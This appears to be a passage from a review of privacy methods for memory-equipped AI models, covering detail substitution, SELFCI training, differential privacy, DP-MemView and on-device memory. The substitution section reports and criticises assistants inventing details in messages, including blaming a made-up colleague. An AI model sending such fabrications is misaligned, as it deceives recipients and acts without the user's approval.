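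Strategy explained only 1% of the variation in the combined score, while scenario explained 98.4%. In some scenarios, the request itself reveals private information. For example, someone who asks for a flexible schedule during chemotherapy reveals an illness no matter how the assistant words the message.

An obvious objection to substitution is that it is lying. Xiao and colleagues call it disclosure management, since a manager needs to arrange cover but doesn't need to know the reason. They exclude medical, legal and safety-critical settings, where the true value matters, and limit substitution to facts about the user. But one of their examples of acceptable behaviour, telling a manager about a "personal appointment" instead of therapy, is vague but true, unlike a made-up training session, which the manager might check. In another example, a user's partner asks about a colleague's misconduct,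 and the assistant blames an invented colleague for a milder breach, which breaks their rule that only facts about the user can be substituted. Most people would want to approve such a message before an assistant sent it, and many would prefer to leave the detail out.

### Training a model to share some facts and withhold others

Filters and rewriting tools work around a model that handles private information badly. SELFCI, the method in *It Takes Two*, trains the model itself. During training, the model receives a task with a list of facts it may disclose and a list it may not, and writes a reason for each decision. Two versions of the model then act as teachers. One sees the reasons for sharing, the other sees the reasons for withholding, and the model learns to write answers that both consider likely:

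loss = λ · D(π ‖ π_share) + (1 − λ) · D(π ‖ π_withhold)

Here π is the model in training, D measures how far its word choices are from a teacher's, and λ sets the balance between the two teachers. The model left out facts the task needed when trained with only the withholding teacher, and disclosed too much with only the sharing teacher. The researchers set λ to 0.5.

The researchers tested a small Qwen model on CIMemories, a benchmark in which a fact can be appropriate to share for one task but not another. After 48 tasks, the untrained model had disclosed about 26% of the attributes inappropriately at least once in five attempts. SELFCI kept this below 5%. On the researchers' main test, the share of necessary facts that the same model included fell only from 65.8% to 64.1%, which suggests that it was not simply sharing less of everything. For another Qwen model, that share fell by six percentage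 points.

The improvement was much smaller on PrivacyLens, where the model acts as an agent with tools. Leakage fell from 56.6% to 47.1%. The training data were synthetic and labelled every fact as allowed or not, so the model may have learned those labels better than it learned to judge new situations. Even a model with perfect judgement would tell a caterer about the pork, because the caterer needs to know.

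### What differential privacy can promise

Researchers developed differential privacy for statistics about many people. It adds enough randomness that the published result would be almost as likely if one person's data were different. If M and M′ are two versions of the data, then for any output,

P(output | M) ≤ e^ε · P(output | M′)

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. Seeing the output can change an observer's odds between M and M′ by at most a factor of e^ε, whatever the observer believed beforehand. This limit holds for each person, whereas a cap on mutual information holds only on average.

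When a system processes one person's text, there is no data from other people to mask it. To provide this guarantee for a single message, the system would have to produce nearly the same output for very different messages, so the output would be of little use in answering any of them. Suppose the system in the diet example stores the true answer to "avoids pork and alcohol?" with probability 73% and the opposite answer otherwise, which corresponds to ε = 1. A stored "yes" then raises the probability of membership from 5% to only 11%, instead of 45%, but fewer than a quarter of the users with a stored "yes" actually follow the diet.

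Tools that rewrite text therefore often use a far larger ε. *Beyond Theoretical Bounds* (2026) tested several at values from 250 to 2,500. Even at 250, the guarantee allows the odds to change by a 109-digit factor, so it has no practical value. Such a tool may still protect people, but only tests can show how well, and the paper found measured privacy loss a better guide than the official ε. *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* (2025) examines a further risk, that an attacker can use a language model to reconstruct the original words from their context.

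*Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) describes a method that scrambles individual characters in a prompt. A model can then restore ordinary words from context, but not a name or an account number. The method therefore suits identifiers, but it doesn't hide ordinary words such as "pork" and "sunset", which may also reveal private information.

A more promising approach limits what the choice of advice can reveal about the user. In *DP-MemView* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026), the model that writes the answer never sees the memory. It receives an instruction from a fixed public list, such as "take blood sugar into account". Trusted software reads the memory and picks the instruction partly at random, favouring those that suit the user. Each choice uses up part of a privacy budget for every trait it might reveal. When the budget runs out, the software gives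 a generic instruction.

With a total privacy budget of 2, an observer who starts out 5% confident that a user has a trait can become at most 28% confident, however many questions they ask. In the tests, a classifier predicted from a 16-turn conversation whether the model's memory contained evidence of the trait. It scored 0.84 to 0.94 when the model read the memory directly and 0.46 to 0.54 with the protected version, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

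The answers included about as much of the required personalisation as those based on the raw memory. However, the models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters and handled raw memory poorly. In one version of the system, each personalised choice used a third of the budget, so the user got only three before the advice about that trait became generic. Splitting the budget into smaller shares allows more choices but makes each one more random. A larger budget makes each choice less random, but a budget of 8 would let an observer's estimate rise from 5% to as much as 99%.

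The guarantee also depends on someone listing every memory that could imply the trait. If the list for religion includes the sunset message but not the diet, the system does not protect what the diet reveals. The trusted software still reads everything, so it matters where that software runs.

### Keeping memory on the user's device

If the memory and the model both run on the user's device, the provider receives neither the conversation nor the profile, so nobody can obtain them from the provider through a court order, a breach or a bankruptcy sale. Running both locally is becoming practical, since a local model has answered 95% of the questions on a standard recall test.

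Storing the memory locally while a cloud model writes the answers protects much less, because the provider receives whatever the device sends. Some systems therefore remove private details from the prompt before sending it. *MemPrivacy* (2026) replaces them with placeholders that show only their type, and the device restores the real values afterwards. *PromptGraph* (2026) also uses placeholders, to protect against a cloud provider that follows the procedure but may try to learn private information from what it receives. It treats guessing the hidden value and guessing the kind of trait from the remaining text as separate risks. For example, a placeholder for a medical condition still reveals that the prompt mentions one.

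Local storage doesn't protect the history if someone gets into the device. A thief, an abusive partner or malicious software could read all of it in one place, and *PromptGraph* explicitly excludes that case. Local storage also doesn't affect what the assistant writes to other people.

### Which party each method stops

| Method | Whom it limits | Who can still infer the trait | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
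| Relevance filtering | The model that answers, and so the people it writes to | Anyone with the full history | Synthetic users; leakage not measured |
| Grouping memories under headings | The model, weakly | Anyone with the full history | Synthetic users |
| Audience check | People who were not in the original conversation | The provider, and recipients of letters drafted alone | 79 synthetic scenarios |
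| Attribution Shield | The provider, and anyone who later gets its log | Anyone who can draw conclusions from the topic | About 36 messages from real users |
| Substituted details | Recipients of a message | The provider, which has the true detail | Scenarios written by a model |
| SELFCI | Recipients of a message | The provider | Synthetic users |
| Private choice of instructions | An outside app that questions the assistant repeatedly | Whoever runs the trusted software | Constructed pairs of memories, some adapted from public text |
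| Memory and model on the device | The provider, and anyone who gets data from it | Anyone with access to the device, and recipients | Follows from the design |

Most of these methods limit exposure to either recipients or the provider, so a user worried about both needs a combination, such as local memory and a model trained to withhold irrelevant facts. Telling the assistant not to assume attributes, as Kaneko and colleagues did, can complement any of these methods because it slows the growth of the record.

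The evidence for most methods in the table comes from invented users or scenarios, although Attribution Shield was tested on real users' messages and Liu and colleagues mixed real prompts with synthetic ones. With real histories, a filter might miss more of what matters, and clues its designers didn't think to list could still reveal the trait.
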